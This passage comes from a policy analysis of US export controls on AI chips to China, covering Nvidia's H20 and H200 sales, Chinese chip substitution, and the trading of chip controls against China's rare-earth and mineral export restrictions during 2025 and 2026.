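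| Copying | A wider gap on private tests and new kinds of work | A wider gap on private tests; Anthropic's accusations |
| Better methods | Good models from small, well-documented training runs | DeepSeek's published work; most developers disclose much less |
| Delay | A gap that widens as training runs grow | No clear widening during 2026 |

The November rule offers an unusually good test of the leakage explanation, because many existing rentals will need a licence to continue after 17 February 2027. Some Chinese developers rely heavily on foreign data centres, while others mostly use chips in China. If the first group's models fall behind the second's during 2027, renting mattered a great deal. The test would be uninformative if BIS approved most of the licences, or if the developers that lost access could buy H200s instead.

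To distinguish copying from better methods, researchers would need to know how much computing power each Chinese model took to train and where its training data came from. Government testers could help by giving Chinese and American models the same unpublished tasks every few months. They could also measure how many agents each country's companies can run at a given price.

Studies of what would happen without the controls mostly estimate China's computing power rather than the capabilities of its models. IFP calculated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if no American AI chips reached China, legally or through smuggling. If Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the United States would gain less than four times as much. In IFP's most extreme case, in which every American company could sell China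 comparable chips, China would gain slightly more than the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until at least 2028.

If the two countries' total stocks of computing power eventually matched the ratios in IFP's first two scenarios, the formula above would put China about 17 months behind with no American chips and about seven months behind with the B30A. The ten-month difference is a rough upper limit on what the controls could achieve, because it assumes no smuggling in the first case and large purchases in the second. Actual purchases have been much smaller. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Washington permitted their sale in December 2025.

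## Whether selling chips to China keeps it dependent

In July 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again, three months after stopping the sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC that America would keep its three best chips from China and sell it the fourth best, in large enough numbers to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Supporters of export controls replied that China was short of computing power and that the H20s would supply it.

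Selling chips to China can advance its AI and keep it dependent on American technology at the same time. A laboratory in Hangzhou that buys H200s can train a better model this year, while its engineers write another year's worth of code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. The size of each effect depends mostly on whether Chinese chipmakers have chips to spare. Suppose Chinese companies import 100,000 H200s, each about as fast as an H100, and Huawei's Ascend 910C is 80% as fast as an H100. If Huawei has unsold chips and each import replaces a Huawei sale, China gains the equivalent of 20,000 H100s and Huawei loses 100,000 sales. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, other customers buy the chips the importers would have bought, so China gains the equivalent of all 100,000 H100s and Huawei loses no sales.

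Chinese dependence on American chips would probably not give Washington much political influence over Beijing, since Drezner's theory implies that rivals concede less than friends under the same pressure. Selling the chips is more likely to weaken Huawei by leaving it with less money for research and fewer customers to find bugs in its software.

### Beijing turns down the H20

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, when Washington began requiring a licence. After the July reversal, Trump announced in August that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales to China. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the administration never published a regulation for the payment.

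Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia then thought it could ship between $2 billion and $5 billion worth of H20s in a single quarter if "geopolitical" issues went away. It sold about $50 million worth. In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that large orders "never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China. Total H20 sales under the new licences were about $60 million, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. That is about 5,000 chips at roughly $12,000 each, and the government's 15% share would have been about $9 million.

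Chinese officials had discouraged the purchases. On 31 July the country's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Officials then advised companies to avoid the chip. The Financial Times reported that some senior figures in Beijing had found Lutnick's remarks insulting, so his explanation of the policy may have contributed to its failure. But the insult can't fully explain Beijing's later order, reported by Reuters in November, that state-funded data centres remove foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them.

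Chinese buyers may also have been waiting for better chips. In 2025 they showed little interest in the RTX 6000D, another card that Nvidia had weakened to meet American rules, because they hoped Washington would allow more powerful ones, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). If China refused the H20 mainly for this reason, it should have welcomed a much stronger chip.

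### Licensed, stored and delivered H200s

In December 2025, Trump offered China the H200, which has more than six times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. Within days David Sacks, then the leading White House advocate of selling chips to China, told Bloomberg that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted semiconductor independence.

The government collected its 25% share as an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings them to the United States for inspection, pays the tariff and sends them on to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) calls this route a loophole that infuriated opponents of the sales. The tariff avoided the constitutional problem with the 15% payment, because the Constitution allows taxes on imports.

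American officials began reviewing H200 licences case by case in January 2026, and Nvidia received its first in February, for small amounts. It told investors that it had no revenue from the programme and didn't know whether China would let the chips in. By May Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that more buyers had licences but deliveries were still negligible. The American government was in more of a hurry than the Chinese one, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

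Beijing loosened its block slightly in the summer. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that ByteDance and Tencent received deliveries in August, but that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts the American allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would need about 840 megawatts to run.

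| Stage | Number of H200s |
|---|---|
| American allowances | Up to 100,000 per company; ten companies approved by May 2026 |
| Chinese approvals expected in July 2026 | Possibly fewer than 200,000 in total |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Delivered to the mainland | About 10,000 to each of several companies; Grunewald estimates 40,000 in all |

Nvidia's accounts fit the smaller figures better than the stockpile of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong that Reuters' two sources described. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. In the previous quarter, such sales were less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue, according to NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Sales over the two quarters therefore came to at most $3.3 billion, enough for about 110,000 chips at $30,000 each. At that price, 600,000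 chips would be worth $18 billion. Either customers had not yet paid for most of the chips in Hong Kong, or the sources' figure was too high.

On 17 November Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned the week before, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

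These events don't fully test Lutnick's theory, because China has received too few of the chips to become dependent on them. But they do show that Washington can't decide by itself how dependent China will be. China has responded as Clayton and colleagues' model predicts, by subsidising domestic chips and restricting foreign ones. Some provinces reportedly cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips.

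According to the Reuters report, Chinese officials told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models but should prefer Chinese processors for running them. These terms were shrewd because Nvidia's advantage is greatest in training, while running models is a larger market and easier for a Chinese chipmaker to enter. If the policy works, China gets American computing power where it most needs it, and Huawei keeps customers who might otherwise have come to depend on American chips.

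### What Chinese companies want

Chinese companies have been much keener on American chips than their government has. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s was for sale in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, or nearly $900,000. That was about three times the price a year earlier, even though Washington had legalised the sales in the meantime. Beijing's import limits now contribute to the shortage, and so to the higher prices Chinese buyers pay.

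ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 cards, at about $11,400 each. The cards are made for powerful office computers and are weak enough to need no special permission. The companies plan to use them mainly for running models, which Beijing wanted to reserve for Chinese chips. One of Reuters' sources said Nvidia might deliver only 5% to 10% of what buyers ordered, or 150,000 to 300,000 cards for these three companies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* gives an even lower figure.

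Buyers sometimes order more than they need when they expect a supplier to ration them, so these orders probably exaggerate demand, but they are still hard to reconcile with a glut of unsold Huawei chips. At present, each extra American chip seems to add nearly its full computing power to China's supply and take few sales from Huawei. This strengthens the case for controls, at least until Chinese factories produce more chips.

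The same orders support one of Huang's claims. After four years of controls and heavy official encouragement to buy Chinese, the country's largest technology companies still prefer Nvidia. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country". But Beijing has weakened the effect of the companies' preference for American technology by deciding what they may buy.

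### How far Chinese chips have replaced Nvidia's

The research firm IDC counts the AI chips that suppliers ship to Chinese customers each year.

| Year | Chips shipped | Nvidia's share | Chinese makers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 1.1 million | 85% | About 15% |
| 2024 | About 2.7 million | Up to 70% | 30% |
| 2025 | About 4 million | 55% | 41% |

Chinese chipmakers' shipments rose roughly tenfold, from about 160,000 chips in 2022 to 1.65 million in 2025, while Nvidia's rose from about 900,000 to 2.2 million. Nvidia more than doubled its sales but lost share because the market nearly quadrupled.

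Huang describes a much steeper fall. He said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share in China had dropped from 95% to 50%, and in October that it was zero. He meant advanced data-centre chips, which the company had almost stopped selling there. IDC's annual figure also includes weaker cards and everything Nvidia shipped before April. Both may be accurate, but the fall to zero reflects American licences and Chinese guidance more than customers' preferences.

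Chip counts also don't measure quality. If all 2.2 million chips Nvidia legally sold in China in 2025 had been H20s, their combined calculating speed would have equalled that of about 330,000 H100s. IDC puts Huawei's total at 812,000 chips. The older Ascend 910B has about a third of an H100's calculating speed and the 910C about four-fifths, so Huawei's chips equalled somewhere between 260,000 and 650,000 H100s. Huawei may therefore already have matched or passed Nvidia's legal sales in total calculating speed. The controls made this easier by limiting Nvidia to a chip with 15% of an H100's speed.

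The change helped Cambricon, a small Beijing company that designs AI chips. Its revenue rose from 729 million yuan in 2022 to 1.2 billion in 2024, and it forecast 6 to 7 billion (up to about $1 billion) for 2025, with its first annual profit. IDC estimates that it shipped about 116,000 chips in 2025, less than half as many as Alibaba's chip division.

But a good part of this output depended on foreign components. CSIS estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million processor dies from TSMC through intermediaries before TSMC stopped the orders. Each 910C uses two, so they would be enough for a million chips. Huawei also stocked up on Korean high-bandwidth memory before Washington restricted it in December 2024. The growth of 2024 and 2025 was therefore partly a result of gaps in the controls, and it can't continue at the same pace unless Chinese factories replace both supplies.

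China would find it difficult to replace American chips. SMIC, its most advanced contract manufacturer, has to make AI chips without the best lithography machines, and many come out defective. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026, but that only about one in five of its best chips worked. Memory limits production even more. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, could supply enough high-bandwidth memory in 2026 for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Huawei hoped to make about 600,000, so it would have to use stockpiled memory for the rest.

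Huawei's published plans support the same conclusion. The Ascend 950, due in 2026, performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 8,000. The earlier 910C has a TPP of about 12,500. In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out this apparent step backwards. A chip designed for running models doesn't need a high TPP, and the 950 handles 8-bit numbers that the 910C could not use efficiently. Still, Nvidia's B200, on sale since late 2024, has a TPP of 36,000.

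China is replacing American chips in its own market faster than it is catching up with American chipmakers. Advocates of sales are right that the controls gave Huawei and Cambricon customers. Opponents of sales can answer that these suppliers still produce only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, so losing the Chinese market to them has not yet created a serious rival outside China.

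### Self-sufficiency before and after the controls

China's government decided to build its own chip industry before the US export controls of October 2022. It set up a national investment fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, and a year later, in *Made in China 2025*, it set a target of meeting 40% of the country's chip demand from domestic production by 2020 and 70% by 2025. The AI chip designer Cambricon was founded in 2016, and Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 AI chip in August 2019. If Beijing wanted independence all along, selling it more chips would at most have delayed that outcome.

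Two facts qualify that reply. First, American pressure began before the chip controls. In 2018 the United States banned its companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and almost destroyed it before Trump relented. In 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List. Beijing's later programmes were partly a response to those measures. Second, the early programmes missed their targets. Factories in China supplied about 16% of the country's chips in 2020, according to the research firm IC Insights, and foreign companies owned many of those factories.

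China's early policy of supporting domestic AI chips lacked willing buyers. In 2022, when Chinese cloud companies could choose freely for most of the year, 85% of the chips they bought were Nvidia's. Subsidies had helped Huawei design an alternative, but it took export controls to get Alibaba to rewrite its software for Huawei's chips. A company that might lose its supply has a reason to pay engineers to make a second supplier's chips work, even if they are worse. In August 2025 DeepSeek said it had chosen a number format in its V3.1 model to suit Chinese chips that would be released soon.

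Beijing kept its limits when Washington allowed H20 sales again, and later when it offered the H200. In December 2025 Reuters reported that officials were also requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new factories from Chinese suppliers. Buyers had seen the H20 banned and then allowed again within about three months, so they had reason to value independence even after sales resumed.

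Nobody can know how far Chinese chips would have advanced if the United States had never restricted sales. Huawei would probably have been in a weaker position in 2026, and Chinese laboratories would probably have had far more computing power. The United States could have made that trade in 2022 but may no longer be able to. Since 2025, Washington has been deciding how many chips to offer a Chinese government that intends to buy as few as it can.

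### Lost sales and American research

Nvidia also argues that sales to China pay for the research that keeps it ahead. In the year to January 2026, it spent about $18.6 billion on research and development, or 8.6% of its $215.9 billion revenue. At that rate, the licensed sales of $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026 would pay for about $200 million of research.

Nvidia reports revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters, so the figures for China in *Segment Information* include products that Chinese companies bought for use abroad.

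| Financial year ending in January | Revenue from Chinese customers | Share of total revenue | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% | not given |
| 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% | about $12.9 billion |
| 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% | about $18.6 billion |

Nvidia's revenue from Chinese companies doubled in the first full year after the stricter rules of October 2023, when the H20 was on sale. It fell by a fifth the following year, but Nvidia still increased its research spending by 44%. Its research is not limited by money now. In the quarter to July 2026, it returned $26 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, more than its research budget for the whole previous year.

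Supply limits Nvidia's sales, and Kress expected it to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028. Making the H200 for China only partly displaces Nvidia's newest products because the chip uses an older design, but Kress told investors that H200 sales to China were less profitable than the company's average. Licensed sales to China made up 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter to October 2026.

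A more ambitious version of the argument is based on what China could have bought. In August 2025 Huang estimated that the Chinese market was worth $50 billion a year and growing fast. If Nvidia spent 8.6% of that on research, it would add $4.3 billion, nearly a quarter of the year's total. That is a real loss if Nvidia could have made the extra chips, and it may become one when supply catches up with demand. But the estimate depends on Washington allowing sales of the best chips and Beijing letting companies buy them.

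If Nvidia gives up $1 billion in Chinese sales, it loses less than 0.5% of its annual revenue, but the same $1 billion would double the revenue of Cambricon, a Chinese chipmaker. The substitution argument is therefore stronger as a claim about what Chinese companies gain than about what American companies lose.

Other American suppliers have suffered more than Nvidia. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared companies whose Chinese customers were put on American export blacklists with similar companies whose customers were not. Shares in the affected suppliers fell by about 2.5% more than expected, a combined loss of $130 billion in market value. The suppliers later had lower profits, fewer employees and less bank credit. They also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any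 list, and the study found no sign that they replaced them with new customers at home or in friendly countries.

These results mostly concern restrictions on named companies before the AI boom, so they are a poor guide to Nvidia. They apply better to makers of ordinary chips and tools, which can't count on American customers to buy what China doesn't.

Forecasts have tended to be too pessimistic about the industry as a whole. In 2020 the Boston Consulting Group predicted that a complete ban on chip sales to China would make American firms lose 18 percentage points of world market share and 37% of their revenue. American firms still have about half the world market, slightly more than when the forecast came out. Part of the difference is because the controls have been far narrower than a complete ban. Much of it is due to demand for AI chips, which the Boston Consulting Group did not foresee.

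### Patents and productivity in China

Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, measured how separate the two countries' technologies were in each field by how rarely each country's patents cited the other's. In fields that were separating, Chinese firms filed more patents but had lower productivity and stock-market values. These firms may be putting their effort into reinventing what they used to buy. That would fit Huawei, which has had to develop its own interconnections, programming tools and now memory.

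The study can't show whether the chip controls increased useful innovation. Most of its data comes from before 2022, and Chinese governments have paid companies to file patents, so patent counts overstate innovation. Separation and government support also tend to occur in the same fields, so it is hard to tell which caused the extra patents. The number of working AI chips and the cost of running a model on them would be more informative than patents.

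### The satellite controls of 1999

Opponents of chip controls often cite what happened to American satellite makers. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed shortly after lift-off. Two American companies helped the Chinese investigate this and other failures, and Congress concluded that they had given away knowledge useful for missiles. From March 1999 Congress put commercial satellites and their parts on the list of military goods, which companies need the State Department's permission to export.

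The rule covered satellite sales to everyone, including NATO allies. Foreign buyers faced delays and paperwork, and a European manufacturer, now called Thales Alenia Space, began to advertise satellites without any restricted American parts. China launched one on its own rocket in 2007. America's share of the world market fell from about three-quarters in the mid-1990s to between a quarter and a half ten years later, depending on what is counted. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents the manufacturers, estimated the lost sales from 1999 to 2009 at $21 billion. Congress let the government relax the rules in 2013, though not for China.

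The satellite episode is good evidence that controls on allies help foreign competitors. It would have been a fair argument against the AI Diffusion Rule, and it may apply to the licences that BIS introduced for Malaysia and Brazil in November 2026. It applies less well to the controls on China, because Europe already made satellites about as good as the American ones, whereas no third country makes a comparable AI chip that it could sell to China. Even if a European company designed one, the foreign direct product rule would cover it if TSMC made it. Demand for satellites also collapsed after the telecommunications bust of 2001, so the satellite controls don't explain the whole decline.

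### The rare-earth restrictions of 2010

In 2010 China mined about 97% of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, catalysts and lasers. That year it cut its export quota by about 40%. Shipments to Japan also stopped for a time that autumn during a dispute over a fishing boat. Prices of some of the metals rose more than tenfold within a year.

Alfaro, Fadinger, Schymik and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, traced how manufacturers responded to the restrictions. They used a language model to identify rare-earth patents and input-output tables to find which industries needed the metals most. After the restrictions, those industries innovated more outside China and exported more. Many of the inventions let manufacturers get the same performance from less of the metal. The equivalent in chips is a method that trains a good model with less computing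 power, which is what DeepSeek became famous for.

The comparison with rare earths fails on the supply side. A company that wanted to replace Chinese rare earths could reopen a known mine, use known methods and produce metal as good as China's. Huawei has to catch up with chips that improve every year, and it has worse machines for making its own. A car maker also spends so little on rare earths that it could pay ten times the price while it looked for a substitute, whereas AI chips are the largest cost of an AI data centre.

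What happened afterwards is more relevant to Lutnick's idea, because it suggests that a supplier can scare its customers, resume sales and keep them. Rare earth prices fell from 2011, and China dropped its quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. Molycorp, which had reopened the main American mine, went bankrupt that June. Most customers went back to cheap Chinese supply, and the world still depended on China for refining when Beijing restricted exports again in 2025.

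Japan was the exception. In 2011 its government and a trading company lent $250 million to Lynas, an Australian producer, and they supported it through the years of low prices. By the end of the decade Japan bought roughly 60% of its rare earths from China, down from about 90%. Japan accepted a higher cost to keep a second supplier in business. China's government is making the same choice when it leaves H200s in Hong Kong warehouses and tells Alibaba to run its models on Chinese chips. It can also enforce that choice more strictly than Japan's government could.

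## What China can withhold in return

In December 2024 the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China, and the next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. A server contains only small amounts of these metals, but manufacturers can't make some parts without them. China also produces most of the world's rare-earth magnets and many of its simplest chips. Beijing can answer an American chip control by withholding goods that American factories need, and in 2025 it did so several times.

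### Materials, magnets and simple chips

China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Chipmakers use the rare earth yttrium to protect the insides of their etching machines. Erbium, another rare earth, amplifies light signals in the long cables between data centres.

| Input | China's share of world output | Uses in AI hardware | Time to replace |
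|---|---|---|---|
| Refined rare earths | More than 90% | Chipmaking machines, optical cables | 3 to 10 years |
| Rare-earth magnets | More than 90% | Hard drives, factory robots, chipmaking machines | About 3 years |
| Gallium | About 99% | Power supplies, lasers that link servers | 1 to 3 years |
| Germanium | About 60% | Optical fibre, fast communications chips | 2 to 3 years |
| Older-generation chips | About a third of capacity | Power and control circuits | 6 months to 2 years |

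The magnet share is from the International Energy Agency and the gallium share is from the US Geological Survey. The germanium and chip shares are industry estimates. The replacement times are rough and assume somebody pays for new plants. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. The company planned to open a large magnet factory in 2028. Gallium can come sooner because it is a by-product of aluminium production, and existing refineries can add equipment to extract it. Alcoa planned to do this in Western Australia, with American and Japanese support, and to supply about a tenth of the world's gallium.

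A Chinese ban on mineral exports to the United States alone does limited damage to AI, because the factories in Taiwan and South Korea that make most of the chips and memory can still buy Chinese gallium. Traders also get round such bans, as they get round American controls on Nvidia's chips. Reuters found in July 2025 that American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico had soared, though neither country mines much of it.

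### Magnets, design software and the H20

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Officials approved few licences at first. The United States normally bought about 600 tonnes of Chinese magnets a month, but in May it received 46. Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week because it had run short of magnets.

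Washington added its own controls, requiring licences for Nvidia's H20 chip in April and for chip-design software in May. Negotiators agreed in London in June that China would ease magnet licensing and the United States would lift some export controls. On 2 July the Commerce Department dropped the software requirement, S&P Global reported. Two weeks later Nvidia said it would soon be able to sell the H20 again.

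American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether they had agreed to ease controls on the H20 chip in exchange for magnets. In June Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the London agreement was not a "quid pro quo". By mid-July he called the H20 control "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets" (Malay Mail, 2025). He later said on television that the United States had offered to lift the H20 controls in return for looser magnet restrictions (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

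The dates make a simple exchange of chips for magnets doubtful. Chinese magnet exports to the United States had risen to 353 tonnes in June, before Washington announced any change on the H20. Beijing may have acted on a private promise, or the software controls may have been enough. Jensen Huang had also met Trump a few days before the announcement, and Lutnick had a separate commercial reason for selling the chip. Fortune (2025) judged that Chinese pressure "likely played a role", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

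If the United States allowed H20 sales partly in exchange for magnets, it gave up little. China bought only about 5,000 of the chips under the new licences, while American factories got back more than half of their usual monthly supply of magnets.

### The October controls and the Busan deal

On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by listed firms. This "affiliates rule" immediately covered thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. Ten days later China announced its broadest mineral export controls so far, adding five more rare earths, including erbium, as well as processing equipment and some battery materials. For the first time, the controls also covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much like America's foreign direct product rule. Chinese officials would review exports for advanced chips, or for AI with possible military applications,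 case by case.

This was a far more serious threat to AI than the gallium ban, because it could reach TSMC in Taiwan and the toolmakers in the Netherlands and Japan. Trump responded by threatening an extra 100% tariff and export controls on "critical software".

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping settled the dispute at Busan, in South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended its October export controls for a year. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for the same period and cut a tariff by ten percentage points. China also agreed to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, and to end its investigations of American chip companies (Fortune, 2025).

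China still requires export licenses for all seven metals it restricted in April 2025, including the dysprosium and terbium needed for the strongest magnets. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) was too optimistic in saying that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed mineral controls.

At Busan, Washington traded away an export control, the affiliates rule, but not its limits on AI chips. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had not discussed Nvidia's Blackwell chips. When he decided in December to allow H200 sales, China made no public concession in return. Beijing got the affiliates rule suspended within six weeks, which is the clearest success for Chinese leverage in these two years.

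### Nexperia

The affiliates rule also contributed to a dispute over chips that cost a few cents each. Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes simple switches and power components for cars and electronics. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the American blacklist since December 2024, so the new rule would have restricted Nexperia too. Dutch court records show that American officials warned in June 2025 that the company would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to get an exemption.

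On 30 September, a day after the American rule, the Dutch government gave itself the power to block decisions at the chipmaker Nexperia. An Amsterdam court then suspended its chief executive. The Dutch minister cited bad management and denied acting under American pressure. China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. About 70% of the company's shipments had come from one plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Carmakers had small stocks of its chips and no approved substitute, and Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico.

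China began allowing civilian shipments again after the Busan meeting, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025. Washington contributed by suspending the affiliates rule for one year, while its AI chip controls played no visible part.

Nexperia remains divided. Its Dutch side stopped sending China wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made. Wingtech lost 406 million yuan (about $60 million) in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026). The Dutch side is suing Wingtech and others for $2 billion over what it calls a rival supply chain (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* reported that the Amsterdam court added new restrictions on Wingtech in mid-November.

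Nexperia's Chinese arm says it began mass production on larger wafers less than 11 months after losing its supply of Dutch wafers, according to China Daily's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026). That is a company's claim in a state newspaper, but it is plausible for such simple chips. It suggests that either side can use older chips as leverage over the other for about a year.

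### The November 2026 rule and the Shenzhen meeting

By late 2026 the truce rested partly on an unwritten bargain that Washington would hold off on new technology controls and China would keep critical minerals flowing (Stan, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, 2026, citing Bloomberg). Neither side was satisfied, and on 6 November American officials told Vice Premier He Lifeng that China must immediately deliver the rare earths it had promised (AsiaOne, *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments*, 2026). Three days later both governments formalised an extension of the truce (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026). China's pause on its October 2025 controls now runs only until 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026).

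On 16 November, BIS released its rule on renting chips abroad. The Chinese commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington insisted on "going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Beijing could easily have retaliated by letting its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony export ban expire as scheduled on 27 November, which would have restored the ban automatically.

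The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's official account of the meeting mentioned neither chip controls nor rare earths, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Ng (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders' earlier meetings in 2026 had produced a tariff-reduction framework and a promise to communicate better about AI risks. Neither side announced a deal in Shenzhen to trade chip controls for minerals.

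On 24 November China extended the suspension of the gallium ban, but only until 27 January (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that a separate ban on exports to American military users stays in place. Analysts quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) link the short extension to the timing of the trade truce.

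China has threatened to retaliate for the remote-access rule but has not visibly done so, and it may still be waiting. Overseas data centres with large Chinese customers have until 17 February to get licences, and both Chinese suspensions end before then. Xi and Trump also expect to meet in Miami in December, which gives Beijing a chance to ask for generous licensing first.

China can also apply pressure without announcing it, by approving export licences slowly. This can keep American factories short of magnets while the truce formally continues. AsiaOne reports that rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that Beijing had learned not to fulfil its side of a promise all at once.

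### Whether to trade security controls

Bessent defended the 2025 bargaining by saying, "They had things we wanted. We had things they wanted." On this view, Washington got magnets for its factories and time to build its own supply, and gave up little that mattered. The H20 was an old design, and Lutnick said Huawei's best chip was already comparable. A government that refuses to trade any export control may have to let car and weapons factories stop production to preserve a rule of modest value.

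But Chinese supply has only partly recovered, and the truce has not lasted long enough for other producers to replace it. The January deadline comes fourteen months after the Busan meeting, while MP Materials planned to open its new factory more than two years after the meeting. China is using the time to improve its chips and memory.

Opponents say the trades damage the controls. In a July 2025 letter to Lutnick, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) warned of "a dangerous signal that critical guardrails are up for negotiation". The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, also objected to the H20 sales. TechCentral's *Trump U-turn on Nvidia spurs talk of grand bargain with China* (2025) described the reversal as upending Biden's use of export controls to preserve an American lead.

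Chatham House is more concerned about allies. In April 2026, it called Washington's recent policy "inconsistent and mercurial", with the president loosening controls while Congress tried to tighten them. Companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan have to plan factories years ahead under rules that may change within months. Washington has also asked the Dutch to give up sales of ASML's machines for security reasons, a request that becomes harder to defend each time the United States treats its own controls as something to sell.

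The damage to relations with allies is so far mostly a prediction. The Netherlands still bars exports of ASML's best machines to China. The November rule took effect during a truce, so Washington evidently doesn't regard every chip control as negotiable. The opponents' argument about Beijing has more support. China restricted rare earth exports in April 2025, won concessions, and imposed much broader restrictions in October.

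Whether lifting a control harms American security depends largely on why officials imposed it. Washington lifted the software controls about five weeks after imposing them, and hardly anyone now argues that this did harm. The H20 is a more awkward case. The government restricted it in April 2025, citing the risk that it would end up in Chinese supercomputers, and the chip had not changed when the government agreed in July to allow sales again.

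### How the two threats compare

A government concedes if doing so reduces its expected loss from a cut-off by more than it would lose by conceding. Suppose American officials think a rare-earth cut-off would cost $50 billion, and put its chance at 50% if they impose a new chip control and 20% if they don't. Holding back is worth up to $15 billion to them, because it lowers the chance of that loss by 30 percentage points. If Beijing also stands to lose $50 billion from tighter chip controls, but puts their chance at 80% if it withholds minerals and 70% if it doesn't, continuing to supply the minerals is worth only $5 billion to Beijing, because it lowers the chance by 10 points.

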